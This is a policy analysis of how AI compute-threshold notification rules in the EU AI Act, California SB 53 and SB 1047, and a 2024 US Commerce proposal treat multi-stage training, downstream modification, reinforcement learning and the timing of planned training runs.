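Expanding a model between training stages complicates the usual formula for training compute, because the number of parameters changes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, doubles it to 200 billion parameters, and trains it on another 5 trillion tokens. Each stage takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Counting only the final stage would halve this total, while applying the formula to the final size and all 15 trillion tokens would give 1.8 × 10^25.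 A rule should therefore require the developer to calculate the compute for each stage and add the results.

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate the model's attempts as well as to train the model on the better ones. If the 100-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on the best 2 trillion, generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10^24. Most of the added compute therefore goes into generation, which a narrow definition of training could exclude.

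### Recent examples

Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, shows how much a developer can add to another company's model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company began with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on mostly code. It used most of that stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000 and fine-tuned the model on selected coding tasks. Cursor then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, with some machines generating attempts while others updated the parameters.

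Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 came from its Kimi K2.5 base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that the company's next model started from the same Kimi checkpoint. For that model, Cursor used 85% of the compute budget for additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the remaining 15% is the base, Cursor added more than five times the base's compute.

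DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a more moderate case. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of its compute went into post-training. For comparison, they estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining it.

| Model | Later training as a share of the total | Later training compared with what came before |
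|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (fine-tuning only) | About 1% | About 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | About 25% |
| Composer 2 | About 75% | About 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | About 85% | About 570% |

These figures are rough, since the Llama number is an outside estimate and the Composer shares come from the company that makes it. Four models are too few to establish an industry average, but they show that the later stages of training can now be far larger than the original pretraining.

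A base model can be enormous by parameter count and still fall well below the European threshold. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, reports that the earlier Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that added three times as much to a base of that size would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Neither company would have used more than 10^25, but the model would exceed it. (This isn't an estimate for Composer 2, because Kimi K2.5 is a later model and may have taken more compute than K2.)

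A rule that counts compute across a lineage also depends on someone disclosing the lineage. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, which co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The dispute was about credit rather than notification, and Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. But outsiders couldn't have added up the compute behind Composer 2 without knowing what it was built on.

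Developers can't keep improving an old base model indefinitely, because its size and design limit what further training can achieve. Training a larger model may eventually be a better use of the money. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### When the count restarts at each stage

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later continues its pretraining with another 8 × 10^25. The model's total training compute is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither run exceeds 10^26. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether the second stage counted. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order didn't specify how to treat fine-tuning or model expansion.

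The European rules are clear when one company does all the training. Paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines treats a provider's later training as part of the same model, even after release. A provider that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to its own model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP must therefore notify the Commission, even if it gives the new version another name.

California's SB 53 also adds training stages together. When a developer calculates whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations, it must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause doesn't mention continued pretraining, but it would be hard to argue that 8 × 10^25 FLOP of it isn't a material modification. The phrase "any further training" would be clearer.

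SB 53 works less well when different companies carry out the stages. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer has used, or intends to use, to train the model. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds another 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company seems to have used enough to be a frontier developer. A notification law that borrowed the clause would need to say expressly that a company's total includes the compute used to train the model it starts from.

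SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million, so fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would usually have met the cost threshold too.

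The fine-tuning limit applied only if the starting model was covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that if the base model was below the threshold, later training would not have counted towards it. A developer could therefore have taken a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, added 2 × 10^25, and remained outside the bill with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The limit was good at separating major changes to very large models from minor ones, but it did not prevent developers from training a smaller model past the threshold in stages.

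### When one notice covers all later training

Paragraph 23 of the European guidelines, which adds together all of a provider's training of a model, also weakens the case for a second notice. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds 4.8 × 10^25 over the next year. The total is now 6 × 10^25, five times the amount in the notice, but under the guidelines this is still the same model that crossed the threshold a year earlier.

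The Commission identifies only two events that currently require notice under Article 52: a model reaching the 10^25 threshold (or the provider learning that it will), and another company making a large enough modification to a model that already has systemic risk. Further training by the original provider is not one of them. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), also reads the guidelines to mean that an original provider's later work never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

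The argument that continued pretraining requires a second notice looks weak, because under paragraph 23 of the guidelines *any* subsequent development belongs to the same model. One could still argue that a second run as large as the first begins a new lifecycle, since under the guidelines a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run". The Commission defines such a run as the foundational training that builds a model's general capabilities, which could describe continued pretraining on general data.

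Some continuing duties partly address this problem. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing its risks throughout the lifecycle. It must also keep the technical documentation up to date, but it only has to give this to the Commission's AI Office on request, so officials have to know when to ask. The AI Office also expects these providers to report proactively and encourages informal cooperation during training. An expanded model therefore remains regulated, but officials may not hear about a particular expansion before it starts.

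Providers that convince the Commission their models don't present systemic risks have an express duty to notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A provider that successfully contests its classification at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have to report an expansion to 6 × 10^25, while a provider that accepted its classification would not. Lawmakers could remove this inconsistency by requiring a new notice whenever a model's planned cumulative compute reaches, say, twice the last reported figure.

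Treating all versions as one model also affects older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission says this deadline covers those models throughout their lifecycle. Taken literally, this would let a provider that launched a model in July 2025 enlarge it in 2026 and still rely on the 2027 deadline. The extra time makes sense for a model that stays much the same, since its provider may be unable to reconstruct old training records, but less sense for new training that the provider planned after the duties took effect.

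### When another company adds the compute

A company that further trains someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") generally becomes a provider once it adds more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission treats an addition of that size as a sign that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly.

Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B, acting independently, continues its pretraining with another 2 × 10^24. The modified model's training compute totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but neither company appears to have to notify regulators. A's model remains below the threshold, and B used only 22% as much compute as A.

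Only providers have to notify, so if B isn't a provider, it has no duty to do so, even though its total under Annex A.1 is 1.1 × 10^25 once the compute behind the existing weights is included. The annex explains how a provider should calculate its compute, but it doesn't define who counts as a provider.

The result is likely but not certain. The one-third mark is only indicative, and the test is whether the modification changed the model significantly. The Commission could argue that taking a model past 10^25 FLOP significantly changes its systemic risk, even if the modification adds only 22% to its training compute. It could also examine who controls the weights. If B pays A to train the model through A's online service, and A keeps the weights, A may count as the company making the modification. A's cumulative compute would then be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and A would have to notify.

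The European Commission doesn't appear to have corrected the gap. As of 1 May 2026, the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no revised version. The Commission's FAQ also uses the one-third criterion.

#### Why the Commission chose a relative limit

Many European businesses modify existing models rather than developing their own, and a Commission spokesperson said they should not be "unduly burdened" for minor modifications, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission also reasoned that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A relative limit accounts for this difference.

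The drawback is that the allowance grows with the compute used to train the original model. Under the one-third criterion, a downstream company can add up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without becoming its provider. That is more than three times the compute that would require notice of a new model in the EU. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the allowance would be 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047's fixed limit would have been 3 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases.

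When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2 exceeded the threshold by a factor of about nine. So the criterion covers the largest downstream projects, but not the 22% addition in the example. A company that makes a modification this large becomes a provider and must include the base model's compute when it checks its total against 10^25.

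#### Compute that the modifier doesn't know

The one-third calculation requires A's training compute, which A may not have published. If B cannot know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

This could reverse the result for B. Its addition of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is below a third of A's actual compute, but about 60 times the fixed limit for a model without systemic risk. B would therefore become a provider if it couldn't estimate A's compute, but not if A told it the figure. As a provider, B would have to include A's compute in its own total without knowing what it is. Requiring the original developer to give its compute total to anyone who receives the weights would solve this and help B work out whether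 it has to notify.

#### Which compute counts towards the third

The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it includes only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means cumulative compute, which includes activities such as generating private synthetic data.

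The choice of which compute to count matters most for reinforcement learning. Suppose B takes A's 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate attempts, and uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the best ones. If only the training updates count, B has added 13%. If generating the attempts also counts, B has added 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 36%, and has become a provider.

Both answers have some support in the text. A's model is below the threshold, which supports the narrower definition, but the modified model's cumulative compute would be 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP, which supports the wider one. B could lose even under the narrower definition if the Commission decides, as Erben and colleagues would, that attempts generated during reinforcement learning contribute directly to updates. The Commission could settle the matter by using cumulative compute for both sides of the one-third comparison.

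#### Several modifications in a row

Small additions of compute compound. Suppose four independent companies each take the previous company's model and train it further with 30% of the compute already used on it. Each addition stays below a third, but the total compute nearly triples, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.86.

| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Share of the model received | Share of the first model |
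|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | | |
| First modifier | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% |
| Second modifier | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.52 × 10^25 | 30% | 39% |
| Third modifier | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.98 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |
| Fourth modifier | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.57 × 10^25 | 30% | 66% |

The outcome depends on what "the original model" means in a chain. If it means the model each company received, none of the four becomes a provider. If it means the first model in the chain, the second company exceeds the one-third threshold and has to notify. Even then, four companies could each add 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP without having to notify, bringing the total to 1.98 × 10^25.

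A single company making all four additions would have a weaker case, because the Commission could treat them as one modification totalling 186% of the original compute. But the guidelines don't expressly require the Commission to add them up, so a notification rule should.

One alternative is to judge a modification by its effects. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. It also considers indirect measures, such as the compute and data used for the change. Comparing behaviour would better detect small modifications with large effects, but it requires a modified model to test, so compute is still the more practical measure for notice before training.

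### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit than the Commission's. They would count fine-tuning towards the threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original model's compute, whether in one addition or several. In the example of companies A and B, the 22% addition would count, and the model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 would exceed the European threshold. They also recommend a reporting duty when fine-tuning passes 15%. This duty would need to specify that B must report.

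The minimum was chosen because most fine-tuning is tiny, typically costing less than 1% as much as pretraining. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, so a rule that counted every modification would produce many notices about trivial changes. At the threshold of 10^26, a 15% addition would cost about $15 million, which few individuals or research groups could afford.

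The 15% is a rounded-up version of the 14.4% more compute that a 2% improvement in test loss takes, and the evidence for it comes from pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos used Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how language models improve with more compute. They chose 2% because they put random variation in test loss at about 1%, and they used an exponent of 0.15 for the relationship between compute and loss:

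0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The calculation shows when an improvement becomes detectable, not when a model becomes dangerous.

The 15% figure may also understate the compute needed to reduce the loss by 2%. The formula applies the exponent to the whole loss, but in the Chinchilla study's fitted curve, the exponent describes only the part above a floor that more compute doesn't remove. If the floor accounted for 85% of the loss, a 2% reduction in the total would take about 2.6 times the original compute rather than 1.144 times. The 15% figure is therefore better seen as a cautious choice than as a measured boundary between minor fine-tuning and disguised retraining.

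The Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts loss, is still a reasonable choice for continued pretraining, because the developer is doing the same kind of training that Chinchilla studied. There is also some evidence that lower loss carries over to later stages. Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, using three amounts of continued pretraining followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three checkpoints of one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that additional pretraining can matter even when much of the later training is reinforcement learning.

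Reinforcement learning has made the reasoning behind the 15% limit largely outdated. Pistillo and Villalobos assumed that fine-tuning usually uses little compute and mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 25% as much compute as its earlier training, and the proportion was far higher for the Composer models. A 15% limit would still cover all these projects, but it no longer separates unusual retraining from an ordinary way of building a reasoning or programming model.

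The assumption about abilities also looks less secure. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. Cursor found that training improved both Composer 2's average performance and its best result from several attempts at the same problem. The improvement in its best result suggests that training expanded the range of problems it could solve. However, Cursor ran these tests itself, and they cover programming rather than general ability, so they don't settle the argument.

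A small amount of further training can sometimes have a large effect. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original training compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones. Lowering the limit to 2% would cover more such cases, but also a great many harmless ones. A compute limit works for large amounts of further training, but the Commission's power to designate models by capability is better suited to small changes with surprising results.

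### Correcting for the savings from model expansion

Adding up the compute used in every stage doesn't fully account for model expansion, because expansion can reduce the total compute a developer needs. Pistillo and Villalobos found estimated savings of 20% to 76%. At a saving of 50%, a developer could use expansion to produce a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total that matches one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cumulative count would correctly record 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

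They propose lowering the threshold for expanded models to allow for this. A 50% saving would reduce it to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. To allow for savings of up to 76%, they suggest 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24.

The evidence is too weak to support the larger reduction. The 76% figure comes from DeiT-B, a small image model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on GPT-Base, both small language models. Another method saved 45% on BERT-Base but only 23% on GPT2-Medium. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the savings may not carry over to a frontier model.

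A special threshold would also treat one efficient technique differently from the others. A developer that halved its compute through better data or a better training algorithm would keep the same threshold, even if its model were just as capable. The special threshold would also create disputes over how many new parameters make a model "expanded", since adding a few could halve the threshold that applies. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by counting all the compute from every stage of an expanded model's training and lowering the general threshold as training becomes more efficient.

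## When a training run counts as planned

Advance notice depends on how large a model will be, which regulators can't determine just by adding up the compute used so far. The final size depends partly on what the developer has decided, and the developer can delay that decision. For example, a developer could start a run with funding for 9 × 10^25 FLOP and leave open whether to continue. If the duty to notify begins only when it decides to exceed 10^26 FLOP, it can train for months without notifying anyone or lying about its plans.

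Laws and proposed rules describe the trigger differently. The EU AI Act refers to what "becomes known", California's SB 53 to what a developer "intends", and a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to what a developer "plans". The same training run can meet these triggers months apart.

### The decisions before a run

A developer decides the size of a training run gradually. Erben and colleagues identify six points in this process and estimate when each occurs. The timings are approximate because companies keep most of their development process private.

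| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough design and the most compute it could use |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Training settings and a tested design |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
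| Launch | Day 0 | How efficiently the chips are running |
| Completion | 2 to 6 months after launch | The final total |

A budget or a chip reservation limits how much compute a run could use, but is weak evidence of how much it will use. If a company reserves 20,000 chips for a year, and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in total. That is enough for two runs above 10^26 FLOP or a dozen smaller ones, and the company may want some of the chips to serve customers. Engineers also run scaling experiments, in which they train a series of small models to predict how a full-sized one will perform. They may then change the full-sized model's number of parameters or the amount of training data, which changes the total compute for the run.

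How early a developer can tell that a run will cross a threshold also depends on how far past the threshold it plans to go. Suppose its estimate at the design stage could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If it plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the run will use between about 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27, so the developer already knows that it will exceed 10^26. If it plans to use 1.2 × 10^26, the range is 4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26, and it can't be sure until much later. Early notification is therefore easiest for the largest runs, and genuine doubt is mostly confined to runs near the threshold.

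### What "becomes known" means in the EU

The European Commission interprets "becomes known" in Article 52 using recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. According to the recital, training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training is complete that a model will cross the threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, which go a little further than the recital, a provider should estimate its cumulative compute before the large pretraining run. It should then notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP and keep monitoring if it is below.

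The guidelines also contain a looser test, under which notice may be due before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". Suppose a provider's best estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but there is a one in three chance that it will need enough extra data to pass 10^25. Going by the estimate, it only has to monitor its compute. Under the looser test, it may have to give notice, depending on whether one in three counts as "reasonably likely". The guidelines give no percentage, so this is open to argument.

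A provider could also argue that the looser test has no basis in Article 52, which refers to knowing that the threshold *will* be met. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could agree. The Commission would have a good answer when the probability of meeting the threshold is high, because any run might fail, and if certainty were required, the duty to notify in advance would almost never apply. But the wording of the Act favours the provider when that probability is 30% or 40%.

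Article 52 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts either. The engineers who run the scaling experiments may know the likely total compute for weeks before the company's lawyers or directors do. Unless the law treats the engineers' knowledge as the company's, a company could delay its duty to notify by circulating the estimate late.

### How the two-week deadline works

Erben and colleagues think developers can usually be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before final pretraining begins. The two-week deadline uses up much or all of that time.

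| When the developer knows | Latest date for notice |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks before launch | 2 weeks before launch |
| 3 weeks before launch | 1 week before launch |
| 2 weeks before launch | Launch day |
| 1 week before launch | 1 week after launch |

In the last case, a 52-day run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would have used 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% of its total, when the notice arrived. Two weeks is the maximum, so a provider that has finished its notice should send it without delay. But the Commission would find it hard to prove which day the provider could have sent it.

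The JRC study by Erben and colleagues is inconsistent about when the first notice should come. Its executive summary recommends an initial notice when the developer has finalised its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before training. A more detailed submission would follow once training is complete, and another once the model is final. The main text recommends notice when the developer commits resources, which the study's timeline puts between a few days and two weeks before training. If the two-week period started at that commitment, notice could be due anywhere from the day training starts to nearly two weeks later.

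Three to four weeks' notice is more useful to officials but is hard to fit with Article 52. If developers become certain only one to three weeks before a run starts, a notice at four weeks would come before the developer "knows", and the Commission could insist on it only under the looser test. A new law could avoid this problem by, for example, prohibiting a developer from starting a run expected to exceed the threshold until four weeks after giving notice. A developer that finalised its plans late would have to wait, and nobody would need to establish when it first knew.

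How much this matters depends on what officials intend to do with the notice. If they need four weeks to prepare tests of the finished model, a notice on the day training starts is early enough for a run that takes two months. If they want the option of stopping the run before the developer has spent the money, they need notice before training starts. They would have to decide on limited information, though, and Erben and colleagues warn that a notice sent before the model exists may be of little use for assessing its risks.

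### What "intends to use" adds

SB 53 doesn't require notice before training, but a notification law could borrow its definition of a frontier developer. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the definition as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The developer must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train the model with more than 10^26 operations.

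SB 53's definition includes compute the developer intends to use, so it covers a run much sooner than a definition based only on compute already used would. At 8 × 10^18 operations a second, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 174 days and passes 10^26 around day 145. A developer that intends to complete the run is a frontier developer under SB 53 from the first day, rather than nearly five months later.

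However, intention matters only after training has begun. A company that has decided to start a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP next month has not "initiated the training of" a model, so that run doesn't yet make it a frontier developer. A law that copied this definition could require notice on the day training starts at the earliest. To require it sooner, lawmakers would have to remove the condition that training has started.

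SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which, taken literally, excludes an unfinished model. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law's words about starting a run and intending to use compute with almost no effect. A notification law should refer to a model that the developer "has trained, is training or intends to train" above the threshold.

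A developer may also know that it will cross the threshold without having intended to. For example, it may realise that its reinforcement learning is using far more compute than it budgeted for and will take the total past 10^26 FLOP. A start-up, on the other hand, may intend to train with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but not know whether investors will pay for it. A law that refers only to intention might not cover the first developer, while one that refers only to knowledge would not cover the start-up until it had the money. Using both words would cover the two cases, but it would also lead to some notices about runs that never happen.

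The California legislature considered the timing problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider how well developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". Wording based on a developer's documents would serve that aim better than wording based on its state of mind.

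### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to requiring developers to report planned training runs. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, would have carried out the reporting provisions of Executive Order 14110. Covered US persons would have had to notify the bureau if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so "within six months". The same duty would have applied to acquiring very large computing clusters.

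Quarterly reports would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A report on 15 April, for example, would have had to include everything planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions about security, safety testing and other matters, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting a run, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

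That last requirement would have made it riskier for a developer to be vague about its plans. Under the EU's rules, a provider that thinks it has no duty to notify sends nothing. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that had reported one run would have had to state every three months that it was neither conducting nor planning another, and that statement would be false if its internal documents showed otherwise.

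#### The missing definition of "plans"

The proposal didn't define "plans". Its introductory discussion referred to "having the intent to develop" a model within six months, while Executive Order 14110 covered companies "demonstrating an intent" to do so. The two differ because a company can have an intention without demonstrating it through outward steps such as hiring staff or reserving chips. The proposal did define "knowledge", by reference to the export control regulations, but didn't use the word in the duty to notify.

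Mozilla (2024) asked the bureau to clarify when a project or idea becomes "planned". Its examples were an early-stage project at a start-up and a plan without the resources to carry it out. Mozilla expected a clearer definition to improve compliance and prevent unnecessary notices.

The definition would also have determined whether the bureau heard about a run before it started. Reporting dates are about 91 days apart. If a company "plans" a run from the time it plans the infrastructure, at least three months ahead, a reporting date will nearly always fall between the plan and the launch. If it "plans" a run only when it is certain, one to three weeks ahead, a reporting date will usually not fall in between. Assuming that decisions are spread evenly over the quarter, the chance of notice before launch is:

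one week ahead: 7 ÷ 91 ≈ 8%

three weeks ahead: 21 ÷ 91 ≈ 23%

A training run can end before the first report on it is due. Suppose a company commits to a run on 16 April, the day after a reporting date, and launches it on 30 April. If the run takes 52 days, it ends on 21 June, and the first report is due on 15 July. The company would have complied with the rule if it had no "plan" before 16 April. Such a late decision may be hard to believe for a run above 10^26 FLOP, because the company would have needed to arrange the chips beforehand. It is more plausible when a company already has the chips and decides to retrain an existing model.

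A short extra deadline would close most of this gap. Companies would have to give notice before launching any run they approved between two reporting dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) proposed additional reports on significant developments that a company had not anticipated, and these could include such runs. It also suggested basing the frequency of reports on how long large runs typically last.

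Industry groups wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reporting, and CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year. If an annual report looked only six months ahead, a company could finish a training run before having to report it. For example, if the report were due each January, a company could adopt a plan in February, train from March to August, and not report the run until the following January.

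#### What happened to the proposal

The bureau had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, when the policy database AGORA collected its copy, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule two months later. The proposal is still worth studying because it is the most detailed American attempt at a rule of this kind. The bureau could easily have corrected its main weakness by defining a run as planned once a company has approved a budget, reserved chips or begun scaling experiments for it, whichever comes first.

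### A run that may or may not be extended

Suppose a company's board approves a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It also authorises the head of research to extend the run by 4 × 10^25 if interim tests go well, and staff put the chance of this at 40%. The expected total is:

0.6 × (8 × 10^25) + 0.4 × (1.2 × 10^26) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If a rule requires notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and treats the extension as part of the same run, whether the company must give notice before launch depends on how the rule is worded.

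| Wording of the trigger | What decides the matter | Notice before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| "Becomes known that it will be met" | A 40% chance of crossing | No |
| "Reasonably likely" to be met | A 40% chance of crossing | Arguable |
| Estimated total | 8 × 10^25 (most likely) or 9.6 × 10^25 (expected) | No |
| "Intends to use" | An intention that depends on test results | Probably not |
| "Plans, within six months" | A contingency plan | Arguable |
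| Authorised maximum | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The expected total is a poor trigger for notification, even though it looks precise. In this example it reaches 10^26 when the chance of an extension is 50%, so the duty to notify depends on whether staff estimate that chance at 45% or 55%. Nobody outside the company can check the estimate, and the staff who make it know that a lower one could avoid the duty. The authorised maximum is easier to check because it is recorded in a dated board decision that an official can read.

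If the company owes no notice until it decides on the extension, the notice comes late in training. At 8 × 10^18 operations a second, the approved run takes about 116 days. If the company waits until the last day to decide and then takes its full two weeks to notify, it will have used about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by then, three quarters of the eventual total. That is still about two weeks before the run passes 10^26 FLOP, but a company with twice as many chips would cross that threshold at about the time the notice was due.

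Using the authorised maximum would produce some unnecessary notices, because companies often approve more compute than they expect to use, to allow for hardware failures and repeated work. In this example, six out of ten such notices would concern runs that never cross the threshold. A company could also delay notice by authorising 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and asking the board for more later. But the second approval would be a new decision, and the law could require notice as soon as the board made it.

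Lawmakers could deal with late approvals by barring developers from training a model past 10^26 FLOP until, say, two weeks after giving notice. A company that hadn't decided whether to cross the threshold could start its run without notifying anyone. If it later chose to cross, it would have to give notice early enough or pause at a checkpoint until the waiting period ended. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $13 million. The company could avoid most of this cost by giving the chips other work, and all of it by giving notice when an extension first seemed possible.

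### Runs labelled experimental

Developers train many models as experiments, and almost all of these are far too small to need reporting. Large runs that developers call experiments are a harder case. The Commerce proposal would not have exempted them, because it covered "any" training run above the threshold and defined training to include any process by which a model learns from data. CCIA thought the definition of a training run was unclear and wanted the rule to list the activities that companies need not report. A list would help with evaluations and other work that involves no training, but exempting "research runs" would encourage companies to label their runs as research.

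The AI Act has an exception of this type. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This is better read as covering only models that the developer doesn't mean to sell. A provider could claim that it also covers an unfinished commercial model, and that no notice is due until release. But every commercial model is in development before it reaches the market, so the advance duty in Article 52 would then never apply. A developer that says it hasn't decided whether to sell its model might still avoid the duty, since the European Commission describes it as covering models "to be placed on the EU market".

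The guidelines acknowledge that smaller experimental runs may come before the large pretraining run, and they distinguish the two by function. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on general text would build general capabilities, so it would count as the large run whatever the developer called it.

A developer can also turn an experiment into a product. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP to test a new design, likes the result, and decides to continue from the last checkpoint with another 1.1 × 10^25. The experiment counts toward the cumulative total, which will be 2 × 10^25. At 8 × 10^18 operations a second, the continued training takes 16 days and crosses the European threshold within the first two. A notice sent on the fourteenth day would reach the Commission two days before the model was finished. The Commission could say that the developer should have foreseen this while monitoring its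 expected compute, but it would need evidence that the developer had thought of continuing, which a waiting period at the threshold would make unnecessary.

### Continuous training

Erben and colleagues describe a possible move from distinct training runs to persistent training, in which a developer keeps updating a model and its compute builds up without a clear start or end. Large-scale post-training also makes it harder to tell when a run is planned. The developer already has an architecture and may need fewer experiments, so some of the stages at which it would normally learn the size of the run are shorter or don't happen.

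One proposal for continuous training is to require notice when a provider commits to a programme that it projects will exceed the threshold within a defined period. Without a time limit, every provider that trains continuously would have to notify at once, because any model that keeps training will eventually pass any threshold.

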